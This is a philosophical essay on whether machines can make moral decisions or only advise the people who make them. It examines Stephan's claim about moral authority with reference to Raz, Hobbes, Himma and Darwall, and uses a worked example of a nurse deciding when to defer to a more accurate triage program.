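# Moral authority and moral advice: can machines make moral decisions, or only advise the humans who make them?

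## The claim, and what authority and advice are

Whether machines can make moral decisions, or only advise the people who make them, is a question for moral and political philosophy as much as for AI ethics. A moral decision here means a choice that settles what will happen when someone may be harmed or wronged. A judge makes one when sentencing a defendant, and so does a family choosing a care home for a parent who can no longer choose. Computer programs already provide information and recommendations for many such choices. Some philosophers and engineers have no objection in principle to letting a program make the decision itself, provided its decisions are good enough. Others, including a number of religious thinkers, hold that moral decisions require a kind of authority that only humans can have, so a machine may at most inform and recommend.

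The disagreement is hard to follow without being careful about the words "authority" and "advice". A police officer has the authority to stop a car, a historian can be an authority on medieval trade, and someone who went to prison for her beliefs can have moral authority, but the word means something different in each case. Advice can also be hard to identify, since the same sentence can be advice from one speaker and an order from another.

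### Stephan's argument

Karl Stephan, a professor of electrical engineering at Texas State University, states the view in MercatorNet's *Will robots ever have moral authority?*, an essay he wrote for his engineering ethics blog. He was answering an article by the journalist Olivia Goldhill in the business news outlet Quartz, for which she interviewed researchers who hoped to make computers handle moral questions. One group, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was trying to program the relevant codes of international law into a machine so that its outputs would comply. The philosopher Susan Anderson and her husband, the computer scientist Michael Anderson, were working on a program to advise healthcare workers who look after elderly patients. They gave the program a few problem cases with the answers they would give, rather than explicit moral rules, and it then dealt with similar cases.

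Stephan does not object to using such programs to help humans decide. He worries about someone installing the Andersons' program in a robot and leaving the robot alone with a patient. He argues that even a robot that could write brilliant Supreme Court opinions should not serve as a justice, because authority in his sense "can only vest in human beings". In his view, robots and computers might be excellent moral advisers, but humans will always have the moral authority and must make the moral decisions.

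Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Making a moral decision requires moral authority.
2. Only persons can have authority.
3. Machines are not persons.
4. Therefore machines cannot make moral decisions.
5. Giving moral advice requires no such authority, so machines may still advise.

One attraction of the argument is that, unlike much of the scepticism in Goldhill's article, it does not depend on machines being bad at moral reasoning. In the extract in Stanford CIS's *Can we trust robots to make moral decisions?*, the philosopher Patrick Lin suggests that ethics may not be internally consistent, in which case a program might crash on meeting a paradox. An engineer could answer Lin by building a program that copes with conflicting principles, but that would not answer Stephan, who has already granted the machine as much skill as anyone likes.

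The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the step that reserves authority for persons, which Stephan asserts more than he argues for. He says he wants to avoid "deep philosophical waters" and cites *Up with Authority*, a 2010 book by the Anglican priest Victor Austin, for the thesis that authority resides only in persons. Stephan adds that people may talk of the authority of the law or of a book, but a live lawyer or expert makes the actual decision.

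According to a review in the magazine Comment, Austin's book distinguishes social, epistemic, political and ecclesial authority, and mainly aims to show that human beings need authority in order to flourish. For example, a lone trombonist cannot play Beethoven's *Eroica*, but an orchestra under a conductor can, so the conductor's authority enlarges what the trombonist is free to do. The "things" that Austin contrasts with persons include the creeds, offices and Scriptures of the church; he was not thinking of computers. In his view, none of these things has full authority by itself; the individual believer has it, and it comes ultimately from God. In a passage that Mars Hill Audio reproduces, Austin also derives "authority" from "author" and adds that an authority must itself have authorisation from "someone or something beyond oneself". This is awkward for Stephan, because if everyone who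 has authority received it from elsewhere, a defender of his view has to explain why people could not confer some of it on a machine.

The legal philosopher Kenneth Himma gives a fuller argument in *The Nature of Authority* (2024). He also begins from the word "author", and reasons that authority works by one party telling another what to do. Telling, in his sense, requires communication between beings who are aware of themselves and of each other, which rules out plants, bacteria and boxes. Himma calls beings that meet this condition "personal", and he counts dogs among them, although they would still have to meet his further requirement of rational competence. His condition therefore concerns a being's psychology rather than its species. Stephan uses "human beings" and "persons" interchangeably, but the two would differ if a machine ever had the psychology of a person. Whether moral judgement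 needs such a psychology is a large question, but the more immediate difficulty is to know what machines supposedly cannot have.

### Power without authority

Authority differs from power. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) defines power over others as a social relation in which one agent can significantly affect the interests, options, beliefs and desires of another, but not vice versa. A bank robber with a gun has this power over a cashier, who has a strong reason to hand over the money but no duty to do so. In *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, David Owens describes the robber's demand as a request backed by a threat, and says that robbers feel no need to present themselves as entitled to the money.

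A good justification does not turn power into authority either. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) cites an example from Joseph Raz, the legal philosopher whose account of authority dominates the modern literature. Someone who protects the public by knocking out and locking up people who have a dangerous disease may be acting rightly. But he exercises no authority over them, because he has not appealed to any duty they have to obey.

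Political philosophers also distinguish de facto authority, which people merely recognise, from authority that someone really has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a state has de facto authority when it keeps public order and people generally obey it, many of them because they think it has the right to rule. Whether it has that right is a separate, normative question. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) applies the same distinction to AI systems in leadership roles. The paper leaves open whether an AI could have authority over a human being, and notes that this may depend on whether authority requires moral responsibility. Whether people will believe that an AI has authority over them, or act as though it did, is a psychological question, and they could do so even if no machine ever has the right to direct anyone.

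Stephan gives examples of both kinds of gap. Hitler's political courts could overrule the regular judges' verdicts and pass death sentences, but in Stephan's view they had little or no moral authority. His other example, which is closer to machines, is bank lending. In the 1960s his father, a loan officer, decided on loans using references, bank records and his gut feelings about the customer. Later loan officers had to consider a computer-generated credit score, and eventually the job sometimes came close to executing an algorithm. The bank seems to hold the power over an applicant with a low score and to exercise it through the computer, though she may well feel that the computer itself has power over her. Identifying who has the power doesn't settle whether anyone has the right to treat her this way.

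### Expertise and the right to direct

A person can also be an authority by being an expert. Philosophers call this theoretical or epistemic authority and contrast it with practical authority. A theoretical authority gives others a reason to believe what she says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a doctor's diagnosis. A practical authority has the standing to settle what someone is to do, so that the directive itself is a reason to act. The encyclopedia's example is a state that enacts a speed limit of 55 miles per hour and so gives drivers a duty they did not have before. Creating such a duty takes a normative power, which is the ability to change people's rights and duties by following a recognised procedure. People also use a normative power when they make promises, but they bind themselves rather than others.

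Having one kind of authority does not give a person the other. Himma points out that an oncologist remains an authority on cancer however many patients ignore her recommendations and die. A sergeant can order a soldier to march without knowing more about marching than the soldier does. Himma also describes a school guidance counsellor who tells a student, "you simply must apply to university". She may know far better than the student what the student should do, but she cannot require it, even though she says "must". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003), experts need not even claim a right to be believed, let alone obeyed.

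Machines are much more likely to qualify as theoretical authorities than as practical ones. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that some AI systems may already qualify, provided that epistemic authority depends on being reliable and well placed to know, and does not require beliefs or an intention to communicate. This challenges the thesis that only persons have authority, because Austin applies it to authority in general and lists epistemic authority among his four kinds. Stephan allows that a robot could be an excellent moral adviser, and an excellent adviser would presumably have to be more reliable than the people who consult it. His view therefore implies that a machine might have theoretical authority on moral questions, so his argument has to be about practical authority, or about some other kind that he calls moral.

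### Command and counsel

The classic treatment of the difference between directing and advising is chapter 25 of *Leviathan*, by the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes observes that people confuse commands with counsels because both use the imperative, so "Do this" may be either. A speaker who commands, he says, expects the hearer to act solely because the speaker wills it, while a speaker who counsels gives reasons based on the benefit to the hearer. He takes examples of both from the Gospels. Jesus commands his disciples when he sends them into a village to untie an ass and bring it to him, since the reason for doing it is their master's will. "Sell all thou hast; give it to the poor" is counsel, because the reason offered is treasure in heaven for the person who does it.

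Hobbes concludes that a man can be obliged to do what someone commands, for instance because he has covenanted to obey, but not what someone counsels, because "the hurt of not following it is his own". He also concludes that nobody can claim a right to be another man's counsellor, and that whoever asks for counsel has no right to punish the counsellor for it, since he asked what the counsellor thought best. Hobbes even calls the asker the author of the counsel.

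Hobbes also requires that counsellors have no interests that conflict with those of the person they advise. They must set out the likely consequences of an action by firm reasoning in plain language, so that the person can see the truth for himself. He distrusts metaphor, appeals to passion and inferences that rest only on the authority of books. He defines exhortation as counsel "vehemently pressed" and suspects it of serving the speaker. By these standards, a recommendation without reasons is poor counsel, whether a person or a computer gives it.

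Hobbes says in the chapter that if a man covenants to follow another's counsel, the counsel turns into the nature of a command, even if the words and the speaker stay the same. This matters a good deal for machines. Suppose a hospital buys a program that recommends treatments, and the managers later instruct the staff to follow its recommendations in every case. The program hasn't changed, but its recommendations are no longer advice to the nurses, who must now follow them.

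Hobbes's definitions do not quite fit moral advice. He assumes that counsel aims at the hearer's own good and that the hearer alone suffers by ignoring it. But someone who advises a friend to own up to a car accident is probably thinking of the person the friend hit, who suffers if the friend keeps quiet. It is better to leave benefit out and define moral advice as a view on what someone ought to do, offered for that person to weigh and, if they choose, reject.

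Owens finds two more faults. A request, like a command, appeals to nothing beyond the speaker's will, so Hobbes's definition of command fails to distinguish the two. People are also sometimes obliged to take advice. A patient may owe it to her family to stay healthy, or may have promised an insurance company that she will do as her doctor recommends, and others can then fairly blame her if she does not. For Owens, command and advice differ in how the obligation arises. A commander binds someone by communicating the intention to bind him by that very utterance. A doctor may know that her patient has a duty to follow her advice, and may say so, but she cannot order the patient to follow it unless they are both in the army.

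People are free to reject advice in the sense that the adviser has no power to decide for them, but rejecting it can still be wrong. A person might therefore have a moral duty to act on a machine's excellent advice even though the machine has no authority over anyone. Stephan does not discuss this possibility.

### Raz on reasons that replace other reasons

Raz made the idea of closing a question more precise. On his account, a practical authority's directives provide reasons with two unusual features.

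Authoritative directives are content-independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on legal obligation, they bind people whether or not the action they call for is a good idea in itself. Lawmakers could usually have required the opposite, and people would have been just as bound. A driver has a duty to keep to 55 because a legislature with the right to set limits chose 55, and if it had chosen 50, she would have a duty to keep to 50. Advice is different because if the adviser's reasons turn out to be bad, and his judgement gives no other ground for trusting him, there is no reason left to follow it.

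Directives are also pre-emptive. Raz, whom Himma quotes, holds that the reason a directive provides "should replace some of" the other reasons rather than be weighed alongside them all. Suppose a driver is late, on an empty road, in a car with good brakes. If the speed limit were just one more consideration, she would weigh it against these and sometimes rightly conclude that 70 was best. If the limit is pre-emptive, her lateness and the empty road no longer count. Star and Delmas add that such a reason counts against her trying to work out for herself how fast she could safely go.

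Raz bases pre-emption on a distinction between two levels of reasons. A first-order reason counts for or against doing something. A second-order reason is a reason to act, or not to act, on some first-order reason, and Raz calls the second kind, a reason not to act on certain reasons, an exclusionary reason. A valid directive provides both a first-order reason to do what it requires and an exclusionary reason not to act on some of the reasons against doing it. Raz calls this combination a protected reason. In *The Service Conception*, Kirby (2017) summarizes Raz's conception of authority as the rightful ability to impose protected reasons on someone, or to change or revoke them.

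Owens describes an officer who orders a soldier to confiscate a car. Inconvenience to the motorist and the bad feeling the confiscation might cause among the townspeople are real reasons against it, but the soldier should not act on them, because it was the officer's job to weigh them before giving the order. The soldier does have to take it into account if the owner needs the car to save his life. Similarly, an employee should follow a manager's instructions even if she thinks another task would be more efficient, but she still has to consider whether the assigned task is dangerous or immoral.

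According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, some critics object that exclusionary reasons are just weighty ordinary reasons, others that people cannot choose which reasons to act on, and others that it is never reasonable to disregard a valid reason entirely. This last group prefers to say that a directive creates a presumption, which strong enough considerations can rebut. Himma thinks the whole theory of exclusionary reasons is false. Directives differ from advice whichever view is right. Even if a directive only creates a presumption, the person under it starts with a question that someone else has settled, at least provisionally.

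A more serious problem is that pre-emption also occurs without practical authority. Owens quotes Raz's admission that a layman who follows expert advice, unable to weigh the matter himself, in effect excludes every conflicting reason he knows of. *Epistemic Deference to AI* describes a position it calls "AI Preemptionism", which holds that users should let a reliable system's output replace their own reasons for believing something. A person can therefore set aside her own judgement completely in favour of a machine's, even if the machine has no right to direct her. On moral matters, this is moral deference, which means believing or doing something because a source says so rather than because one sees why it is right. Because deference describes only what the follower does, it does not show that the source has practical authority, which is a right to require something of her.

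*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) attributes to Raz a distinction between normative and material conditions for being able to claim legitimate authority. The material conditions are that the claimant can communicate directives to the people concerned, and that those people can identify the directives and their content without weighing the reasons for and against. A computer that prints "loan refused" meets both conditions, so far as its output goes. The second condition matters because it helps separate authority from advice. The political theorist Richard Friedman, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, argues that if people can recognise an authoritative utterance only by judging whether its content deserves acceptance, then authority has collapsed into advice or rational persuasion. If a loan officer must satisfy himself that each refusal is right before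 it takes effect, the computer is advising him.

### Orders, calls, signals and coins

Some everyday cases put pressure on these definitions.

Suppose a doctor tells her patient to go to hospital, and he ought to go. She has theoretical authority, but he decides whether to go. Owens calls talk of doctor's orders "a grumpy metaphor". He also notes that the patient may believe everything she says and still stay at home out of fear. The patient has then accepted her opinion but not taken her advice. Advice therefore offers a reason to act as well as contributing to someone's beliefs, but it does not impose a reason by decree.

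A referee who awards a penalty has the right to settle the matter. Owens classes verdicts and announcements with commands, because a judge who says "I pronounce you guilty" creates obligations by saying it, and so does a referee. The penalty stands even if a commentator with a better view can see that there was no foul. The commentator then has theoretical authority about the foul, while the referee has practical authority over the penalty. A referee might also have a sensor that signals when the ball has crossed the goal line. The signal informs him if the rules allow him to overrule it, but if the rules make it final, it settles whether there was a goal, because the people who govern the game have given it that authority.

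A satnav's "turn left" is in the imperative, but Hobbes warned against reading much into that. The driver has no duty to turn, and a local who knows a better road can ignore the instruction without wronging anyone. A stranger to the city may follow every instruction without thinking, so that the satnav completely pre-empts her own judgement, but still nothing has authority over her. In a passage that Kirby quotes, Raz groups authority and advice with what he calls technical devices, and says that a person who relies on any of them keeps her "ultimate self-reliance", since her own judgement led her to rely on it. The driver decides where the car goes, even if she only decides to follow the satnav.

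A traffic light is also a machine, and a red light is not advice. The driver's duty to stop holds even when no other car is in sight, so it is content-independent, and it excludes her opinion that crossing would be safe. The light has no rights over her, so it is natural to say that legislators and highway officials settled that she must stop, by making a rule about red lights and installing one there. But a timer or a road sensor turned the light red at that moment, and no human being decided that this driver should wait.

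The traffic light is a harder case for Stephan than his robot judge. He can say that all the authority belongs to the people who made the rule, and he would probably be right. But then he cannot infer directly from "only persons have authority" that "a person must make each decision", because persons may use their authority to let a mechanism settle particular cases. One could fairly reply that a minute's wait at a junction matters little and that decisions about dying patients are different. That reply appeals to the stakes, or to the kind of judgement a decision needs, and would require its own argument.

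Suppose a hospital has one bed and two patients with equal need and equal prospects, and the doctors toss a coin for it. The coin has no expertise and no rights. It determines which patient gets the bed, but the result counts because the doctors decided to toss. Hardly anyone would say the coin had made a moral decision, even though no person chose between the patients. People would more readily say this of a program that ranked the patients by need, because its output would depend on facts that bear on who should have the bed. But that alone gives the program no more right to allot the bed than the coin had. "Settling" a matter can mean determining what happens or having the right to determine it, and a device can do the first even when only people have that right.

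### Three meanings of moral authority

The word "moral" adds another ambiguity. When people say that someone has moral authority over a decision, they may mean that she has the right to decide a moral question. They may mean that she is answerable for the decision, so that others can ask her to justify it and can fittingly blame her for it. Or they may mean that her words on moral matters carry weight because of her character or record.

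Stephan uses the phrase in all these ways. His objection to the robot judge concerns the right to decide. His question about the care-home robot, whom the police would come for if something went wrong, concerns answerability. So does his remark that a person who hands her decisions to a machine shares with its makers "whatever moral authority remains in the situation". He also says that moral authority can be destroyed, and gives the Nazi courts as his example. Neither meaning fits that statement very well. The judges were certainly answerable for what they did, but corruption destroyed the respect due to their verdicts, and perhaps also any right they had to give them.

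Moral weight, the right to decide and answerability don't always belong to the same person. An imprisoned dissident may have enormous moral weight but no right to decide anything. A magistrate caught taking bribes may keep the legal right to decide cases until someone removes him, though nobody would look to him for moral guidance. A bank robber is answerable for what happens to the cashier but never had a right to decide it.

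Some philosophers would resist separating authority from accountability so sharply. Stephen Darwall, as Star and Delmas explain, ties practical authority to the standing to hold people accountable. If someone is standing on my foot, I can demand that he get off it, and my demand has authority even if I have no special wisdom or means of enforcing it. On Darwall's view, a pre-emptive reason exists only where someone has the standing to hold others to it. Star and Delmas side with Raz against him, and start from the simpler idea that practical authority is normative authority over action instead of belief. Even if Darwall is right, his account makes the person under authority accountable to the person who has it, whereas Stephan needs whoever decides to be accountable to whoever may suffer from the decision.

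How well his argument holds up depends on which meaning is used. If moral authority is the right to decide, the opening premise is plausible for decisions that bind other people, but only in the sense that nobody may properly make them without that right. The robber example shows that people can still make them without it. The conclusion should then be that machines may not make such decisions, not that they cannot. The claim that only human beings can have the right is also less obvious than it first looks, because parliaments and courts have it, and Himma treats these as composite agents. Austin would presumably answer that the people in them hold the authority. Even if he is right, the traffic light example suggests that this does not rule out decisions made by machines.

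If moral authority is answerability, the case for restricting it to persons looks much stronger, since it is hard to see what blaming a present-day machine would achieve or express. Some person must then answer for whatever the machine does, and Stephan says the robot's owners and programmers must. But owners can answer for decisions they did not make, as employers do for their staff, so a machine could decide the case while a human remained answerable for the decision.

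If moral authority is the weight that someone's words carry, the argument undermines its own last step. An adviser whose words carry no moral weight is hardly an adviser. Anyone who holds that machines can never have this sort of authority should be as doubtful about taking their moral advice as about obeying them, yet Stephan is comfortable with taking their advice.

A reader can easily accept both premises by taking "authority" in a different sense in each. Moral decisions seem to require authority if it means the right to decide, as a judge needs a commission to try cases. Authority seems to belong to persons if it means being able to answer for a decision, since a robot cannot be guilty of anything. In those senses, the two premises together prove nothing. To connect them, Stephan would have to add that only someone who can answer for a decision can have the right to make it.

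## Does judging better give a right to decide?

Stephan grants that a machine might judge moral questions very well but still denies that it would have any authority. The strongest opposing argument starts from the same premise. If a program's decisions are better than a person's, judged by the reasons she actually has, then she has every reason to do as it directs, and it is hard to see what else the program would need to have a right to direct her. Raz's theory of authority comes closest to supporting this argument. He sets out what makes an authority legitimate, as well as what a directive is, and his conditions for legitimacy hardly mention human beings.

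### What Raz requires of an authority

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that legitimate authorities serve the people under them by helping them do what they already had reason to do. According to its central claim, the normal justification thesis, A normally has authority over B if B would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by accepting A's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. B's reasons go beyond her own interests, as Adams notes in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, so they can include what she owes to other people.

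Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, explains the appeal of Raz's thesis by comparing authority with advice. Someone might take a friend's advice on a trivial matter to spare the friend's feelings, but people normally take advice because it is likely to be sound. Similarly, Raz thinks people sometimes accept an authority to identify with a group, but the normal reason to accept it is that it is likely to direct them well. He therefore justifies authority by the quality that makes advice worth taking, and much of the criticism of his thesis starts from that resemblance.

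Suppose a community nurse often has to choose which of two patients to visit first, and a program that reads the patients' records makes the right choice more often than she does. She has strong reasons to start with the patient who needs her more. If she would act on those reasons more often by treating the program's instructions as binding, the program appears to satisfy the thesis. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr 2019) applies the same thesis to government decisions.

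Authority of this kind varies from person to person and from subject to subject. *Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley 2023) uses Raz's example of a state that regulates drugs, which may have authority over most people about which drugs are safe, but not over a pharmacologist. Similarly, the program might have authority over a newly qualified nurse, but not over a colleague who judges urgency better than it does. It would have no authority over either nurse or colleague about whether to go on strike.

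Raz also requires directives to rest mainly on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them, a requirement he calls the dependence thesis. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) illustrates it with a yacht club board that bans inflatable water toys from the marina. The board may consider its own administrative convenience, but it should act primarily on reasons the members have, such as their interest in a well-run club. A program designed to maximise the nursing agency's fees would fail this requirement even if its instructions sometimes suited the patients. A program designed to find the sicker patient could meet it, if the requirement is only that the output depend on the right facts. Kirby's stricter version requires the authority itself to attempt to assess and weigh the reasons. One can doubt whether a program attempts anything.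 But anyone who rejects machine authority on this ground has to explain why the attempt should matter to the nurse if the results are good.

Some decisions are worth making for ourselves, even if we make them badly. Raz's independence condition therefore limits authority to matters where conforming to reason is more important than deciding without help. As Kirby explains, Raz thinks people partly create their own moral world by choosing their projects, commitments and relationships. A yacht club member who has no interest in water toys loses nothing by leaving the rule about them to the board. Placani notes that the condition might not be met if deciding the question were an important exercise of the member's autonomy.

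The independence condition would probably stop a program from having authority over whom the nurse marries, but not over which of two patients she visits first. Her mistakes about visits would harm the patients, so it would be odd for her to insist on a right to make them. The condition applies to people as well as machines, so it would also stop a wise aunt from having authority over the nurse's choice of husband.

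### Whether anyone could know

Raz adds that people must be able to know that an authority meets his conditions, because otherwise they could obey the right authority only by luck. They need not have investigated, but they must be able to find out through a reasonable inquiry, which can be longer the more important the matter is. The nurse might compare several hundred of the program's past recommendations with what later happened to the patients.

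Kirby finds Raz unclear about whether people under an authority must also believe that it is legitimate. Raz's claim that people who obey an authority keep their self-reliance makes sense only if they do. But Kirby argues that Raz's defence of governments that promote the good life cannot require this belief, because such governments also need authority over citizens with false beliefs about what is good. If authority does require belief, the program has none over a nurse who distrusts it, however accurate it is. If not, the program could have authority over her even while she sincerely and mistakenly denied it.

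Placani doubts that people can have the knowledge Raz demands. She distinguishes believing something from accepting it, which means acting as if it were true. A person may believe that a tall ladder is stable but not accept that it is until she has checked, because she could be hurt if she is wrong. When the nurse learns that she would do better by treating the program's instructions as binding, she gains a reason to act as if it had authority but, in Placani's view, not a reason to believe that it has authority.

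Raz could answer that if legitimate authority consists in meeting his conditions, then evidence that the program meets them is evidence that it has authority, and the nurse has nothing further to find out. However, Raz allows that the conditions are not always sufficient, so this answer will not work in every case. Someone who denies that machines can have authority will think Placani has described the nurse's position exactly.

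Placani also argues that a person may be unable to compare the value of getting a decision right with the value of making it herself. Raz concedes that in such cases "whether one is then subject to authority is undetermined". A patient deciding whether to have another round of chemotherapy could be in this position even if she had access to a perfect program.

Placani's most serious point for moral decisions is that Raz never fully explains "right reason", his term for what an authority is supposed to help people conform to, and people with different values and traditions will test an authority against different conceptions of it. Placani adds that Raz's conditions seem to require people to keep checking an authority's performance, while pre-emption requires them to set aside the reasons they would check it against. These requirements may be less contradictory than they look because, according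 to Quigley, Raz forbids people to act on the excluded reasons but not to think about them. The nurse could then follow the program all week and review its record on Friday, but the review will be useful only if she has some way of telling which recommendations were right.

### A hundred decisions

Suppose she does. The nurse and the program judge the same 100 pairs of patients, and in every pair one patient really should come first. She is right in 80 cases and the program in 95. Their errors are independent, so the program is no more likely to be wrong about a pair when she is wrong about it.

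They are then both right in 76 cases (0.80 × 0.95 × 100) and both wrong in one (0.20 × 0.05 × 100). They disagree in the other 23, with the program right in 19 (0.20 × 0.95 × 100) and the nurse right in four (0.80 × 0.05 × 100). Her results depend on how she handles those 23 cases.

| What the nurse does when they disagree | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follows her own view | 80 |
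| Overrides the program half the time, at random | 87.5 |
| Always follows the program | 95 |
| Overrides 3 of its 4 errors and 2 of its 19 successes | 96 |
| Overrides all 4 of its errors and nothing else | 99 |

Overriding the program at random lowers her score a lot because the program is usually right when they disagree. On average she gets 9.5 of the disagreements right by following it and 2 by overriding it, which, added to the 76, makes 87.5. When she overrides selectively, she corrects three of the program's errors but reverses two of its correct decisions, so she finishes only one ahead of it. If she reversed four correct decisions instead of two, she would finish on 94 and would have done better to follow the program every time.

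In general, overriding the program helps only if she reverses more of its errors than its successes. The disagreements contain 19 successes and four errors, so she has to be almost five times as likely to override an error as a success. This gets harder as the program improves. If it were right 99 times in 100, she would have to be about 25 times as likely.

She could do this if she sometimes had information that the program lacked. Quigley calls this accidental expertise. In one of his examples, a government has sensibly restricted travel between districts during a pandemic, and someone has a sick relative a few streets away, just across a district boundary. She has no special knowledge of epidemics, but she knows that her relative is suffering and that she could help. Laws have to be fairly coarse to work, so ordinary people will sometimes have good reason to think that a law is wrong in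 their case. The nurse is in a similar position if a patient has just telephoned, sounding confused, and the call is not in the records.

Quigley thinks cases like this are a problem for Raz, who makes exceptions for a person's areas of expertise. The nurse cannot know in advance when a patient will telephone. So she has to consider, for each instruction, whether she knows something that matters, and exclusionary reasons are meant to rule out that kind of deliberation.

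The example also depends on an agreed standard of right answers. Biopsies can establish which of 100 scans showed a tumour. But if the 100 decisions were about whether to tell a dying patient the truth, the program's score of 95 might mean only that its answers matched those of whoever marked the test. One experienced nurse might give the program 95, and another, with different ideas about honesty, might give it 70.

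Whether their errors are independent matters just as much. A program that learned from the decisions of nurses like her may have learned their mistakes too. If all five of its errors fall among her 20, she and the program disagree in 15 cases and it is right in all of them, so overriding it can never raise the score above 95. If none of their errors coincide, they disagree in 25 cases and she is right in five, so overriding the program in only those five would give 100. Scores of 80 and 95 fit either situation, so she cannot tell from them alone whether checking the program is worthwhile.

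The count also gives all mistakes equal weight. If catching one heart attack makes the nurse delay two routine dressings, her total falls by one although her patients are better off.

### Reasons of the wrong kind

Several philosophers deny that the program would have any right to the nurse's obedience, even if the figures showed that following it every time was best.

Himma imagines someone who is never wrong about morality and always tells people to do what it requires. People ought to do everything this person says, but only because morality already requires it, and being told adds nothing to their obligation. If perfect moral judgement does not give someone the power to create duties, being right 95 times in 100 can hardly do so. The nurse should visit the sicker patient first because he is sicker, and the program's instruction helps her find out which patient that is.

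Raz replies to arguments of this type that authorities do change people's reasons when they solve coordination problems, such as which side of the road to drive on. Himma agrees that the rule changes drivers' reasons, but he thinks someone who drives on the wrong side does wrong by endangering people who expect others to follow the rule, and that disobeying the rule is not a further wrong.

The nursing agency has coordination problems too. Ten nurses could divide 60 patients between them in many acceptable ways, and somebody or something has to pick one so that no patient gets two visits while another gets none. If the program picks, each nurse gains a reason to keep to her own list because the others are keeping to theirs. A program with much worse judgement could give her the same reason. Quigley adds that coordination alone is not enough for authority, because a tyranny can coordinate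 people by threatening them.

Himma also compares two imaginary countries. The officials of Coercia are infallible about what right reason requires and make exactly that the law. They never listen to the citizens, whom they consider an inferior race, and the citizens would overthrow them if they could. The elected officials of Consentia judge no better than anyone else, but they consult the public, who can remove them. If better judgement is enough for legitimacy, Coercia's government is legitimate, and the thesis gives no ground for calling Consentia's legitimate. Himma thinks the thesis is wrong about both countries.

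Himma tests the thesis without the independence condition, which Raz could invoke by saying that the citizens of Coercia have strong reasons to govern themselves. The example still helps in thinking about machines. If an infallible computer replaced Coercia's officials, the racial contempt would disappear but the citizens would still have no say. The computer should therefore seem much less objectionable only to people whose main objection is to the contempt, not the exclusion.

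Himma makes a related point about enforcement. If a child steals from a neighbour, the child has wronged the neighbour, but the right to punish the child normally belongs to the parents. The neighbour may be right about what the child did and still have no standing to punish them. Similarly, correctly detecting every lapse by the nurses would not by itself entitle a program to discipline them.

Darwall objects in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that the thesis offers "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. A large bribe may give someone a reason to want to believe that the earth is flat, but it is not evidence for that belief. Similarly, the benefits of treating someone as an authority are reasons to do so, but they do not give her authority.

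In *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, McBride (2011) sets out Darwall's counterexample to Raz's thesis and Raz's reply. Darwall supposes that he has good reasons to save for retirement, that he would act on them best by doing whatever a financial expert told him to do, and that he has no sufficient reason not to. He stipulates that he would do better by treating her as having the standing to tell him what to do than by merely believing what she says about investments. The thesis then appears to give her authority over him. But she has no right to his obedience, and if he spends the money on a boat, he has been imprudent but has not disobeyed anyone. McBride points out that the example is a problem for Raz on his own terms, because Raz holds that exercising authority involves invoking a duty to obey.

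Raz agrees that the expert has no practical authority, but he denies that she satisfies the thesis. Once she has named a fund, he argues, Darwall should believe that it is the right one for him because an expert recommends it. If Darwall believes this, he knows what to do as well as she does, so he no longer needs to treat her directive as binding in order to do better. McBride reconstructs two principles behind this reply. The first is that nobody satisfies the thesis on a question if both parties know the answer equally well once the instruction has been given. The second is that the person who receives the instruction must be able to know that the other knows better.

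This reply protects Raz's thesis, but it removes most of the case for machine authority. When the program recommends a patient and the nurse, knowing its record, believes the recommendation, she is as well placed as the program to judge whom to visit first. The program has given her excellent evidence, but it has no authority over her. Raz still recognises authority where a directive coordinates people or fixes a boundary that reason leaves vague, such as the minimum driving age, but accuracy is not the main qualification for those tasks.

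The reply has some odd consequences. If a nurse did not believe the program, the difference in knowledge would remain, so the program might seem to have authority over nurses who doubt it but not over those who trust it. The reply may also undermine the authority of many laws about food and medicines, which rest largely on expertise. If these laws lost their authority over people who believed the experts, Raz would have to base much of the state's authority on coordination instead. McBride notes that, on these principles, the thesis would not count even the financial expert as a theoretical authority, though she obviously is one. One could reasonably conclude that Darwall's example shows a real gap in the thesis and that Raz has not closed it.

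Adams explains the gap by separating two claims a commander makes, that he knows better what reasons the other person has and that he is the one who determines how she responds to them. A stranger who tells a smoker in the street to stop may be right about the smoker's reasons, but the smoker can still fairly ask who the stranger thinks he is. Adams thinks it is often rational to defer to someone who has no standing to demand deference, so a theory of authority has to justify the demand as well as the deference. He proposes four conditions, which he calls duty, precedence, acceptance and trustworthiness. Scott Hershovitz similarly argues in *The Role of Authority* that being able to do what authorities do is not enough to have authority. The political philosopher David Estlund has said of public decisions that being an expert does not make anyone the boss.

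For Darwall, the missing element is accountability, because he ties all practical authority to it. In *The Second-Person Standpoint*, he gives the example of a private who refuses a sergeant's order to do push-ups. The private has made a mistake and has also, in some sense, wronged the sergeant. If the nurse carelessly ignores the program, she may wrong the patient, and perhaps her employer, but it is very hard to believe that she wrongs the program. On Darwall's view, that is a good reason to deny that the program had authority over her.

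### Replacing one's view or weighing it

Even if the nurse has no duty to obey a program that judges better than she does, she still has to decide how to use its answer. She could adopt it in place of her own, or treat it as evidence and weigh it with whatever else she knows.

The argument for replacement, as *Epistemic Deference to AI* presents it, is that if a source has a record of reliably outperforming someone, giving her own view any weight risks making her less accurate. The nurse who overrode the program at random and got 87.5 is an example. As with the satnav, replacing her view with the program's would not make the program a practical authority. In *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, McMyler (2014) gives the similar case of a gardener who copies a neighbour's techniques without question but isn't obeying her, because she hasn't told him to do anything.

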